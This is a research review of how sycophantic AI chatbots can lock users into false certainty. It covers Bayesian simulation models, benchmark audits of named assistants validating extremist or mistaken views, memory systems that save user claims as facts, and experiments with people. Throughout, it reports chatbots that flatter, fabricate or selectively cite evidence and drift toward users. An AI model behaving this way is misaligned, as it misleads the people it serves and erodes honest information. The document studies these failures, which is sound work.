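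1. The user states a view drawn at random from her current belief, as in the fair process.
2. The chatbot privately draws two items of evidence, with the usual likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5.
3. The chatbot picks something to tell her.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, using her own idea of how the chatbot picks.

In the third step, the chatbot validates what she just said with probability π, the sycophancy rate, and otherwise reports one of the two items at random. A fabricating chatbot validates her statement by reporting whatever best supports it, true or not. A selective chatbot must report one of the two real items, so it picks the one that supports her statement more.

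The user is also either naive or informed. A naive user takes every reply to be impartial. An informed user knows that the chatbot may be validating her and how it would do so, but not how often. She first considers every rate of validation from 0 to 1 equally likely, then revises her belief about the rate along with her belief about vaccines.

In the simulations, vaccines are safe, every user starts out 50% sure that they are, and a conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates and counted the users who at any point became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. They chose these settings arbitrarily from values that seemed plausible, and report that the overall pattern doesn't depend much on them.

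### Why validation splits people faster than a fair process

Very few naive users become falsely certain when the chatbot is impartial. When it fabricates evidence, the share rises with the sycophancy rate, π, and reaches one half at π = 1. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds instead of 100 and found that 44.5% of naive users became falsely certain at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

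The fair process, in which the chatbot of Batista and Griffiths answers with a typical example of whatever the user proposes, also produced an even split, but the two chatbots change beliefs differently along the way. A user who is 60% confident that vaccines are safe says "safe" six times in ten. The fully sycophantic chatbot then gives her a favourable item, which raises her confidence to 69.2%. The other four times she says "dangerous", gets an unfavourable item and drops to 50%. Her average next belief is 0.6 × 69.2% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 61.5%, compared with exactly 60% in the fair process. A user at 40% moves to an average of 38.5%, so the sycophantic chatbot amplifies a leaning in either direction.

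A gain of 1.5 points seems small, but it recurs every round and grows into a large difference in where people end up.

| Present belief that vaccines are safe | Chance of ending certain they are safe: fair process | Chance of ending certain they are safe: full sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% |
| 69% | 69% | 90% |
| 77% | 77% | 97% |
| 84% | 84% | 99.5% |

A user of the fully sycophantic chatbot needs about 17 replies on average to reach 99% confidence one way or the other, compared with about 60 in the fair process.

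At full sycophancy, a user's first reply matters much more than it did before. It explains about 23% of the eventual variance between users instead of 4%, and two users whose first replies differ end up certain of opposite things 62% of the time. But Chandra and colleagues go too far when they write that the outcome follows from the opinion the user first expressed, since 26% of users in their model end up certain of the opposite.

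To separate sycophancy from plain unreliability, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes things up at random. It misled fewer people than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate of random or sycophantic replies above zero. If all its replies are random, about 23% of naive users will reach false certainty within 100 rounds, but they won't stay there, because the next item they hear is as likely to favour vaccines as not. Under full sycophancy, a user who is 99.2% sure that vaccines are dangerous has a 99.2% chance of hearing another item against vaccines.

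### False certainty that lasts and false certainty that passes

The simulations count everyone who ever crosses the 99% line, including people who would later have come back. For lock-in the difference matters.

Someone who is almost certain of the wrong answer says "dangerous" nearly every time. She then sees a favourable item only if the chatbot replies impartially and happens to pick a favourable one, which has probability 0.6 × (1 − π). This is less than half when π is above 1/6, the same threshold as for misread evidence and one-sided questions.

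Below a sycophancy rate of 1/6, a naive user's error cannot last. At a rate of 0.1, about 3% of naive users would cross the threshold at some point, compared with 0.8% with no sycophancy, but all of them would eventually recover if they kept talking. Even at this rate, Chandra and colleagues find significantly more false certainty than with an impartial chatbot. At a rate of 0.5, 31% would cross the threshold, and most of them would not recover even if they kept talking.

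### Selected truths

Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot that never says anything false misleads fewer naive users than the fabricating one. The share it misleads still rises with π, even though every item a user receives over the hundred rounds is true.

If the user says "dangerous", a selective chatbot can show her an item that supports this unless both of the day's items are favourable, which happens 36% of the time. About 15% of naive users would eventually become falsely certain at full sycophancy, and about 6% at a sycophancy rate of 50%. The rate above which false certainty sustains itself rises from 1/6 (about 17%) to 5/12 (about 42%). Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, which is above both thresholds.

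However, requiring accuracy protects users largely because the simulated chatbot has only two items to choose from in each round, a number chosen for convenience. A real assistant answering a question about vaccines has far more true facts available. With ten items per round, the selective chatbot would fail to find an unfavourable one only about once in 165 rounds. It would hardly ever need to lie, and its naive users would fare about as badly as those of the fabricating chatbot. Requiring accuracy therefore helps most on questions where the evidence is scarce or nearly all on one side.

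### How ideal is the ideal Bayesian?

The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she gives zero probability to the chatbot picking its replies to suit her, and no amount of agreement can change a probability of zero. This violates the condition in the merging theorems that a person must not rule out what is actually happening. Her reasoning is therefore ideal only relative to a false assumption about her source, which qualifies the claim in the paper's title that delusional spiraling occurs "even in ideal Bayesians".

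The informed user is the better test of the title's claim. She gives agreement less weight than disagreement. If she says "safe" and a chatbot that may fabricate contradicts her, she knows the reply was impartial and gives it full weight, so her confidence in "safe" falls from 50% to 40%. If the chatbot agrees, the reply may have been flattery, so the first agreement raises her confidence only to 53%. She also learns about the chatbot as they talk. If it always agrees, she comes to treat its agreement as worthless and stays near 50%.

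Chandra and colleagues found that informed users became falsely certain far less often than naive ones. With the fabricating chatbot, informed users' risk was highest at moderate rates of sycophancy. It was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and fell from 0.6 on, where the flattery is frequent enough for users to detect.

The risk kept rising with π for the selective chatbot, and at high values of π it was greater than for the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose vaccines are safe and an informed user keeps saying that they are dangerous. A fully sycophantic fabricator agrees with her 100% of the time, which looks odd. A fully sycophantic selective chatbot agrees 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot in a world where vaccines really are dangerous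 would agree 60% of the time, and a hundred replies are too few to tell those two apart reliably. She could tell them apart by saying "safe" for a while, since the selective chatbot would then agree 84% of the time and the impartial one in the dangerous world only 40%. But she says what she believes, so she runs this test less often as she becomes more certain that vaccines are dangerous.

### A ceiling for informed users

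An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 sets an upper limit on how often a user with a correct model of her source can become falsely certain.

Suppose vaccines are safe, and follow the informed user's odds that they are dangerous, which start at 1 to 1. Each reply multiplies these odds by

probability of the reply if vaccines are dangerous ÷ probability of the reply if they are safe

If vaccines are safe, the average multiplier is the sum of each possible reply's multiplier times that reply's probability. This probability cancels the multiplier's denominator, leaving the reply's probability if vaccines are dangerous. Those probabilities add up to 1 across all replies, so the odds stay at 1 on average. With impartial items, the multiplier is 2/3 with probability 0.6 and 3/2 with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020)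 gives the general proof.

Suppose each user stops talking once her odds that vaccines are dangerous reach 99 to 1, meaning she is 99% sure of something false. The average odds across users still cannot exceed 1. Odds are never negative, so if more than one user in 99 stopped at 99 to 1, those users alone would push the average above 1. A user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous is therefore at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long she talks.

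The true chance is usually somewhat lower than this limit. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that the limit is exact only if the odds never jump past the target. With an impartial chatbot in the vaccine model, the odds jump past it from 86 to 130, and the chance is 1/130. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice.

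The argument assumes that the user assigns the correct probabilities to the replies. An informed user gets her probabilities by averaging over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so the 1% limit applies to the average risk over those rates. The risk at a particular rate can be higher. For example, it could be 4% across a quarter of the range, but only if it were practically zero everywhere else. A low hump in risk at middling rates is therefore consistent with the limit.

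Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases that remain after mitigation, compared with an impartial chatbot, as small. Konigsberg found false certainty in fewer than 0.2% of informed users at every rate tested, but each rate had 800 to 1,500 conversations, so this is at most two or three users per rate.

Given this limit, the title can only mean that sycophancy can make a well-informed Bayesian falsely certain more often than an honest source would, but on average no more than about 1% of the time. Two such users who talk with equally sycophantic chatbots become certain of opposite things at most about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for two naive users at full sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in an economic model of persuasion, whom a prosecutor can sway even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. The same limit applies to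 the judge. If he starts at even odds and convicts only when he is at least 99% sure of guilt, no strategy he understands can get him to convict more than one in 99 innocent defendants.

They reply in effect that small rates matter at scale, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. This is true, but it also applies to honest sources. The impartial chatbot in their model would eventually make nearly 8 million of a billion naive users temporarily certain of something false, because its evidence is weak and some users would by chance see more misleading evidence than others.

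Most real people are presumably somewhere between naive and informed, and the limit can be extended to them. If a user gives the chatbot's true sycophancy rate a prior probability *w*, her risk at that rate is at most 1/(99*w*). This ceiling is about 10% when *w* is 10%, but about 50% when *w* is 2%, which is no protection. So a vague awareness that chatbots flatter may do little unless the user also gives substantial probability to the rate at which hers actually does.

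Awareness of sycophancy may also fail to protect people for reasons outside the model. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept believing what the chatbots said, which an informed Bayesian would rarely do.

### What informed users pass on

Konigsberg adds a friend who trusts the user and talks with her for ten rounds after she has finished with the chatbot. At full sycophancy, the friend of a naive user ends up on average 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial, and the friend of an informed user ends up 9.8 points less confident. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but still pass on a bias too moderate for anyone to notice.

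On a milder reading of these numbers, the informed user is largely passing on her ignorance. At full sycophancy, the fabricated replies have nothing to do with whether vaccines are safe, so both kinds of user, and their friends, must average 50%. The 11.4 and 9.8 points are the gap between that average and where a friend would be if the user had learned something true. But in the model, she also offers the friend items drawn from her own belief, which the friend takes for independent observations. This does more harm than saying "I looked into it and couldn't tell."

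### Two valleys

The informed user stays safe by discounting flattery. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) treats the liking for flattery as a separate quantity, using mathematics from physics. Its model tracks *H*, a person's log-odds in favour of a delusional view. *H* is zero when the person is undecided, positive when they lean towards the delusion and negative when they lean towards reality. Two forces act on *H*.

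The first pulls her back towards the view she would hold without the chatbot. It comes from two rates at which she switches between the views, and if both equal *r*, it pulls towards 0. The second is feedback, which pushes *H* further in whatever direction it already points, with a strength *a*. This gain is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes being flattered, so it vanishes if either is zero. Together they give

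rate of change of *H* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

The function sinh *H* is close to *H* when *H* is small and grows exponentially when *H* is large. The right-hand side is therefore about (*a* − 2*r*)*H* near 0. If *a* is below 2*r*, a small leaning shrinks and she returns to indecision. If *a* is above 2*r*, a small leaning grows until the sinh *H* term is large enough to stop it.

Ghosh and colleagues picture a person's belief as a point that moves downhill through a landscape and settles in the lowest spot nearby. Below the feedback threshold, the landscape has one valley, with its lowest point at 50%. Above the threshold, 50% becomes the top of a ridge with a valley on each side, and a nudge near the top determines which valley the belief settles in. More feedback makes the valleys deeper and harder to leave.

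In this model, the user settles at more moderate beliefs than words like "delusional" suggest. With a gain 20% above the threshold, she settles at 74% or 26% confidence. At twice the threshold, she settles at 90% or 10%, and reaching 99% requires a gain almost eleven times the threshold. In Chandra and colleagues' model, nothing pulls the user back, so she keeps drifting towards complete certainty. The two models therefore make different predictions about long conversations with a mildly sycophantic chatbot, which could be tested by checking whether people's confidence levels off.

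If a person already leans towards a view, the chatbot can strengthen that lean even when the gain is too low to produce path dependence. Suppose someone's two switching rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so that on her own she would settle at 60% in the delusional view. A gain of 1, which just reaches the threshold for an undecided person with both rates at 0.5, takes her to 82%. She has no second stable state until the gain passes about 1.7, so up to that point the model predicts amplification of an existing difference without path dependence.

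In this model, a chatbot that selects true facts is worse for the user than one that invents them. Ghosh and colleagues let the selective chatbot slant its sources in proportion to the user's present view, with a factor *b*. If the user gives cited sources a weight *k*, the slant adds *bk* to the feedback gain, so the loop is stronger for users who trust citations more. The slant has this effect even on a user who is immune to flattery. The model agrees with Chandra and colleagues' result that informed users do worse with the selective chatbot. The two models disagree about naive users because Ghosh and colleagues assume that the supply of confirming facts never runs out, whereas Chandra and colleagues allow two per round.

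A follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), puts many such people in a social network, where each is drawn towards her neighbours' views. A few well-connected "teachers" ignore everyone else and move steadily towards the truth. They always pull the others out of the delusional valley eventually, because their log-odds keep falling at a constant speed forever and so their pull grows without limit. The more informative result is how long this takes. Under a fixed budget, a few fast-moving teachers can do it sooner than many slow ones, provided the teachers all start out sufficiently deluded themselves. However, the model gives no way to convert its time into days.

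### Restarting from neutral

Ghosh and colleagues propose a test for sycophancy based on the ridge between the two valleys. A user starts several separate conversations undecided, with a slight bias in each. If the chatbot offers conflicting evidence from one conversation to the next, it may be sycophantic. In their simulation, 50 runs all began close to 50%, and some ended in each valley.

Chandra and colleagues' model can show how well this test would work. A fully sycophantic chatbot leads a user who starts at 50% to each answer equally often, so five long conversations would all agree only one time in sixteen. With an impartial chatbot, long conversations nearly always lead the user to the truth, but two conversations of only ten replies each would lean toward opposite answers about 21% of the time, and the test would raise a false alarm.

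The test also depends on the user starting from neutral. If she begins all five conversations by saying that vaccines are dangerous, the conversations will agree with each other 23% of the time. If she is already 69% confident in that view, they will agree 60% of the time, and she may take the agreement as proof that the chatbot is reliable. People who have become convinced need the test most, but they are also the least able to start from neutral. In a better version, the user would argue for "safe" throughout one conversation and for "dangerous" throughout another. A fully sycophantic chatbot would then give opposite answers every time, whatever the user privately thinks.

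### Numbers nobody has measured

Neither model is fitted to data on people. Chandra and colleagues simulate their users, and nobody has checked that a real person moves from 50% to 60% after one reply, or states the less likely view four times in ten when she is at 60%. Ghosh and colleagues don't say how to measure the liking for flattery or the switching rates, so nobody can tell which side of the threshold a person is on. The two models show that a mechanism can work and what it needs, but their percentages are not forecasts. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how a person and a chatbot amplify each other's false beliefs, does have some empirical support.

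Both also treat the chatbot's sycophancy as fixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy grows with the user's satisfaction, speeding up the spiral. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) derives sycophancy from how people check answers. In their model, a user doesn't know how reliable the assistant is in her field, and the company wants it to look as reliable there as it advertises. If she checks all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what she believes. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, its best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers, although agreement itself earns the company nothing. No pattern of checking makes truthful answers the best policy.

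This would be a problem for the user in the vaccine model, because true items against her view become more surprising as she grows more certain, and those are the items she would check and the company would most want to avoid. Cheng and Reshidi also predict that the same assistant will be more sycophantic on some topics than on others, depending on how reliable it is on each, so a single value of π could not describe it.

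## Do current assistants adapt to the user in the way the models assume?

In the models of sycophancy, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest message and validates it at a fixed rate. A real assistant's position may also drift as a conversation gets longer, and many assistants now keep notes about the user that they read in later conversations. Findings about these behaviors go out of date quickly. Much of the best-known evidence concerns GPT-4o, a model whose overly agreeable update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and we can infer little from it about the assistants people use now.

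### Agreement within a reply

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, tested ten chatbots on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts held 180 conversations of ten prompts each, playing someone who was curious about extremist ideas, already held them, or was thinking of acting on them. They classified each reply by whether it challenged the user, offered several viewpoints, changed the subject or validated what the user had said.

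Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 uncritically validated the user in 3% to 7% of replies. The rate was 19% for Meta AI's Llama, 21% for Character.ai and 24% for Gemini 3. Replika and Nomi, companion apps that people use for friendship, had the highest rates, at 43% and 49%. The tenth chatbot, Arya, from the fringe platform Gab, actively encouraged or escalated the user's views in 76% of its replies.

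In Chandra and colleagues' model, a naive user's false certainty can sustain itself once a fabricating chatbot validates more than one reply in six. Five of the nine mainstream chatbots exceed that rate. But the model assumes that all other replies are impartial, and here more than half of the mainstream replies argued against the user. If every reply that didn't validate a false belief contradicted it, the belief could last only if the chatbot validated it more than half the time. The right threshold for these chatbots is between one in six and one in two, because some of their replies only listed both sides or changed the subject. Nomi's validation rate is close to one in two. Developers have presumably trained their models to resist extremism, so chatbots may agree with users more often on other subjects.

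For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each in autumn 2025. The conversations were about vaccine conspiracies, UFOs, delusions of grandeur and homemade scientific theories. The language model Kimi K2 played the user, and ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5 replied. Half of the conversations took place on ChatGPT's website, where research assistants pasted in every message. The other half used the API, the programming interface through which most researchers test models.

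On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much flattery, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice as ChatGPT-4o. It still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn. Graders gave each instance one to three points, so this could mean mild flattery in almost every reply or strong flattery in about one in three.

The results also depended on the interface and the date of the test. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. In August 2025, an earlier benchmark found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from ChatGPT-5 through the API. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name was the same. Anthropic reports a similar difference for Opus 5, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai with safety instructions than through the API without them. That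 test did not measure sycophancy, but it is another reason to doubt that a rate measured through an API applies to the product people use.

An assistant can adapt even if the user never states an opinion. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their politics. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations. A chatbot that moved at random would do so about half the time, so 60% is weak evidence of adaptation, but 90% is strong evidence. Depending on the user, the chatbots also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources.

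The effect was strongest for users with extreme views. If assistants treat real users the same way, sycophancy increases as a belief becomes more extreme, and lock-in happens more easily than in a model with a fixed rate of sycophancy.

There is less evidence about the newest models. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models as personal agents (assistants that keep notes and carry out tasks), including four recent releases: GPT-6-Sol, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When a simulated user put forward a dubious claim over five turns, these four challenged it in 28% of conversations.

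### Drift as the conversation grows

A language model processes the conversation so far each time it replies, so something the user wrote an hour ago can still affect the answer. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* by asking a model a question, giving it something to discuss or read, and asking the question again.

In some tests, two models debated moral dilemmas and potentially unsafe requests for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 had changed its answer in 55% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. When the other model tried to persuade them by supplying information, the figures were 73% and 27%. When asked to choose an action that implied a position, each model also chose differently about 40% of the time after the debate. In the persuasion tests, most changes in stated views came within the first few rounds, but changes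 in action became much more common as the conversation went on.

Reading had a smaller effect. After reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers to survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Their answers tended to shift toward the politics of the text. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after doing its own web research, so random variation in its answers probably explains little of the 13.5%.

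Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences most relevant to the survey questions, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. They conclude that the broad framing of a text matters more than the specific information in it. This is only partly right for Grok 4, because the fifty most relevant sentences alone shifted its answers as much as the whole text did. Either the framing or the information seems to be enough to shift its answers.

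Changing one's answer after hearing a good argument is not a fault, and the arguments here came from another model. But this kind of drift would make the early part of a conversation matter more than it does in the models of sycophancy. In those models, when a user voices a passing doubt, the assistant gives her evidence that supports it. An assistant that responds to the whole conversation would give her less of this evidence, because her earlier messages would still affect its answers.

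Dukić and colleagues looked for drift by scoring the risk of each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (critical). The average, excluding Arya, rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Claude's score did not change, while scores rose by 0.1 for Grok, 0.3 for ChatGPT, 0.5 for DeepSeek, 0.8 for Replika and 1.5 for Nomi. In some conversations, Nomi's replies rejected an extremist story at first but had adopted it by the end.

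These figures come from only 18 conversations per chatbot. The analysts could also write their own follow-up prompts and were told to press a chatbot when it validated harmful ideas or reasoned inconsistently, so some of the increase may reflect harder questions.

Dukić and colleagues also report that validation tends to persist. Among mainstream chatbots, after a validating reply, the next one was also validating 39% of the time, compared with about 20% of replies overall. Differences between the chatbots could explain most of this gap without any drift. Nomi and Replika supplied over half of the validating replies, so the reply after a validating one usually came from a chatbot that validates often. If each chatbot had validated at its own constant rate, regardless of its earlier replies, the 39% figure would still have been about 32%.

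Drift can also go the other way. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often on the website. But ChatGPT-4o did so most on the fourth turn and less after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation continued, which is more useful to someone whose delusion is growing.

### How a remark becomes a fact on file

Starting a new conversation clears the old messages from the model's context but keeps anything the assistant has saved. A memory system usually extracts short notes from a conversation, searches them when the user asks something new, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before replying. The model may then treat an opinion the user once expressed as information.

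One of Mao and colleagues' simulated users believes that throwing things away is always wrong and recommends cataloguing and keeping everything, which the user calls "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the method. The agent tells the clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

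In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared saved notes with the full conversation. Their benchmark, MIST, contains about 600 questions on science, medicine and morality, each with a simulated conversation in which the user expresses a misconception. Among the questions a model answered correctly without any context, they counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

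In March 2026, GPT-5.2 changed its answer on 5.7% of moral questions when it could read the whole conversation, and on 41% when it had notes from the memory system Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% to 40%. The effect was much smaller on questions about science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

The notes had this effect partly because they left out the assistant's side of the conversation. Mem0 saved little more than one short note per moral conversation, usually about what the user believed. The rate of switching was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (44%) or criticized it (42%). With Zep, which also records some of what the assistant says, criticism reduced the rate from 25% to 16%. With Mem0, the rate fell to 7% if the user admitted the mistake.

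The notes could also help when the user's belief was correct. In those cases, the model corrected 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral questions when given Mem0's notes, compared with 72% when given the full conversation. A memory system that works this way passes on the user's view whether it is right or wrong, much as the sycophantic chatbot in the vaccine model does.

Mao and colleagues let each agent decide what to save. After a five-turn conversation, they kept only the agent's notes and asked it three neutral questions in a new session. They measured failure as the average of four signs that the agent relied on the claim, such as siding with it or treating it as fact. The failure rate was 68% when the agent had saved the claim and 36% when it had not.

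The 36% cannot be adaptation to the user, because the agent in the new session had no record of the earlier one. It is how often the questions alone led the agent to an answer that fitted the claim. With one agent program, Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate was 71% for GPT-5.5 and 15% for GPT-6-Sol. Newer models improved mainly because they save fewer claims and are less likely to give such answers even without a saved claim. Saving the claim still has nearly as much effect as before. Across the four families with a recent release, it raised the failure rate by 24 percentage points in the newest models, compared with 29 points in their predecessors.

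The note itself may not cause all of that effect, because an agent that found a claim convincing might be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the difference between saved and unsaved claims fell from 32.5 points to 28, so differences between tasks explain only a little of the difference.

The notes often made the claim sound more settled than the user had. In 39% of the runs that Mao and colleagues annotated, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a background fact or a standard procedure. In 25%, the note omitted that the claim had come from the user. An agent that reads such a note cannot easily tell an old remark from an established fact.

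Whether an agent saved a claim depended heavily on how the user phrased it. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims the user gave as personal opinions, but 74% of the same claims when the user presented them as notes to keep. OpenClaw, another agent program, saved 7% of the opinions and 77% of claims presented as a method for future tasks. A small difference in phrasing at the start of an exchange can therefore affect every later conversation for as long as the note remains.

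A saved note could make a belief more path-dependent than sycophancy within a single conversation does. Suppose two people are both 50% confident that vaccines are safe, but one opens with "dangerous" and the other with "safe", and the assistant permanently saves each remark. It supports the saved view in some fraction of its later replies and picks a true item at random in the rest. If that fraction is above one in six, naive users will all become certain of the view in their note, whatever they say later, whereas below one in six everyone reaches the truth. Without such notes, even full sycophancy leaves the outcome partly to chance.

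On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate in MIST was well above one in six with Mem0 (41%) but only just above it with Zep (18%). On science and medicine, it was well below one in six with every memory system. But these rates are measured across different questions, whereas the threshold applies to repeated replies about one claim. A rate of 40% could mean that the assistant gives way 40% of the time on every question, or that it always gives way on 40% of questions and never on the rest. In the second case, memory would lock in some beliefs and have no effect on others.

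### Is the note at fault, or the model that reads it?

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how memory systems extract notes. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, put more of the blame on how models use those notes. In their example, a user who once mentioned learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space later asks whether it is. The assistant should answer from the evidence and ignore the memory.

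They tested seven memory systems with two open models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without a memory system and 56% to 63% with one. The share of its answers that followed the user's mistaken memory rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. The smaller Qwen3-8B did worse, and with one system it followed the user's mistaken memory 65% of the time.

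When given the whole earlier dialogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the mistaken memory 33% of the time, about as often as with the better memory systems. In MIST, the full conversation did much less harm than the notes, possibly because the conversations often contained the assistant's corrections, which the notes could leave out.

For three of the systems they examined closely, Xiang and colleagues found that about 60% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information. For example, when Qwen3-8B was given both an outdated preference and the updated one, it often followed the old one. A user who has changed her mind may therefore still get answers that suit her earlier opinion. Asking the model "Are you sure?" worsened its performance on average.

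### When personal information makes a model more independent

Besides a user's claims, an assistant may have information such as the user's age, job or personality. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by giving them invented profiles of this kind. Another model then compared each personalized reply with one written without a profile. If profiles made no difference, this model would rate the personalized reply higher on any given quality about half the time.

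When users asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was usually warmer and more hedged, but it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as greater independence. However, the replies often questioned the user's account by pointing to traits in the profile, and telling an anxious person that her anxiety is the problem may be no more accurate than agreeing with her. On moral questions where other people had judged the user to be at fault, profiles did not consistently change whom the models blamed.

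The effect was the opposite in debates. When the user disagreed with a model's argument, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 73% of comparisons. In a further test with Qwen3 235B, adding neutral text unrelated to the user had no effect, but basic demographic details alone made the model more open.

Kelley and Riedl then had one copy of Qwen3 235B argue against another for ten rounds. The defender became more likely to abandon its position with each round. Knowing the challenger's profile did not make the defender significantly more likely to do so, but it abandoned its position more often when the challenger argued from invented personal experience. A user who argues from her own life may therefore shift an assistant more easily than one who cites evidence.

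This makes it hard to predict how personalization will affect a belief. Compared with an assistant that doesn't know the user, one that does might push back more when she asks for advice about whether to vaccinate her child, and less when she argues with it about vaccines. The models of sycophancy don't include this difference, because the user in them only states her beliefs.

### Users who cannot be persuaded

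Feedback can make a belief path-dependent only if the assistant and the user respond to each other. These tests examine only how the assistant responds. Language models played most of the users, often with instructions to hold a view or keep objecting, and many of the conversations followed a fixed plan. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used people, but they were analysts playing a part. The tests show that assistants in many products respond to the user in the way feedback requires, but not that this changes what anyone believes.

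Simulated users may also write unlike real ones. Bensal and colleagues asked people to judge samples of their conversations. The share that most raters found at least partly realistic was 90% for scientific conversations, 76% for moral ones and 94% for real chats. The share that at least one rater found very realistic was 38% for scientific conversations, 82% for moral ones and 96% for real chats. A real user might also have noticed the flattery, checked a claim elsewhere or stopped replying. Kimi K2, which played the user, kept replying for all 20 turns, even in a conversation with ChatGPT-5 in which it was supposedly riding in an ambulance.

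## Do experiments find that talking with AI moves people apart?

Some experiments find that talking with AI moves people apart, but mostly when the researchers have instructed the chatbot to agree with its user. In a large experiment with a chatbot that behaved like an ordinary product, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. These experiments record what real people think or choose after a conversation, unlike the tests with simulated users.

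### Chatbots with instructions to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with a chatbot, and rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups. One group talked with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o told to affirm their view, one with a disagreeable version that questioned it, and one with an unprompted version that had no special instructions. A control group talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

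Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, gives the main results:

- The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points.
- The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. It also lowered certainty.
- The unprompted chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

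People probably moved apart in these experiments, although a rise in extremity doesn't always mean that they have. Each experiment had similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who tend to start on opposite sides of these issues. If supporters and opponents of gun control each move 2.7 points away from the middle, the gap between them grows by 5.4 points.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots offered facts, people who had talked with a sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who had talked with a disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or disagreed, this difference did not appear. The result supports the formal models' assumption that one-sided evidence changes users' beliefs but warmth alone does not.

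*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined they had done something that users of a Reddit forum had judged wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized it. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives.

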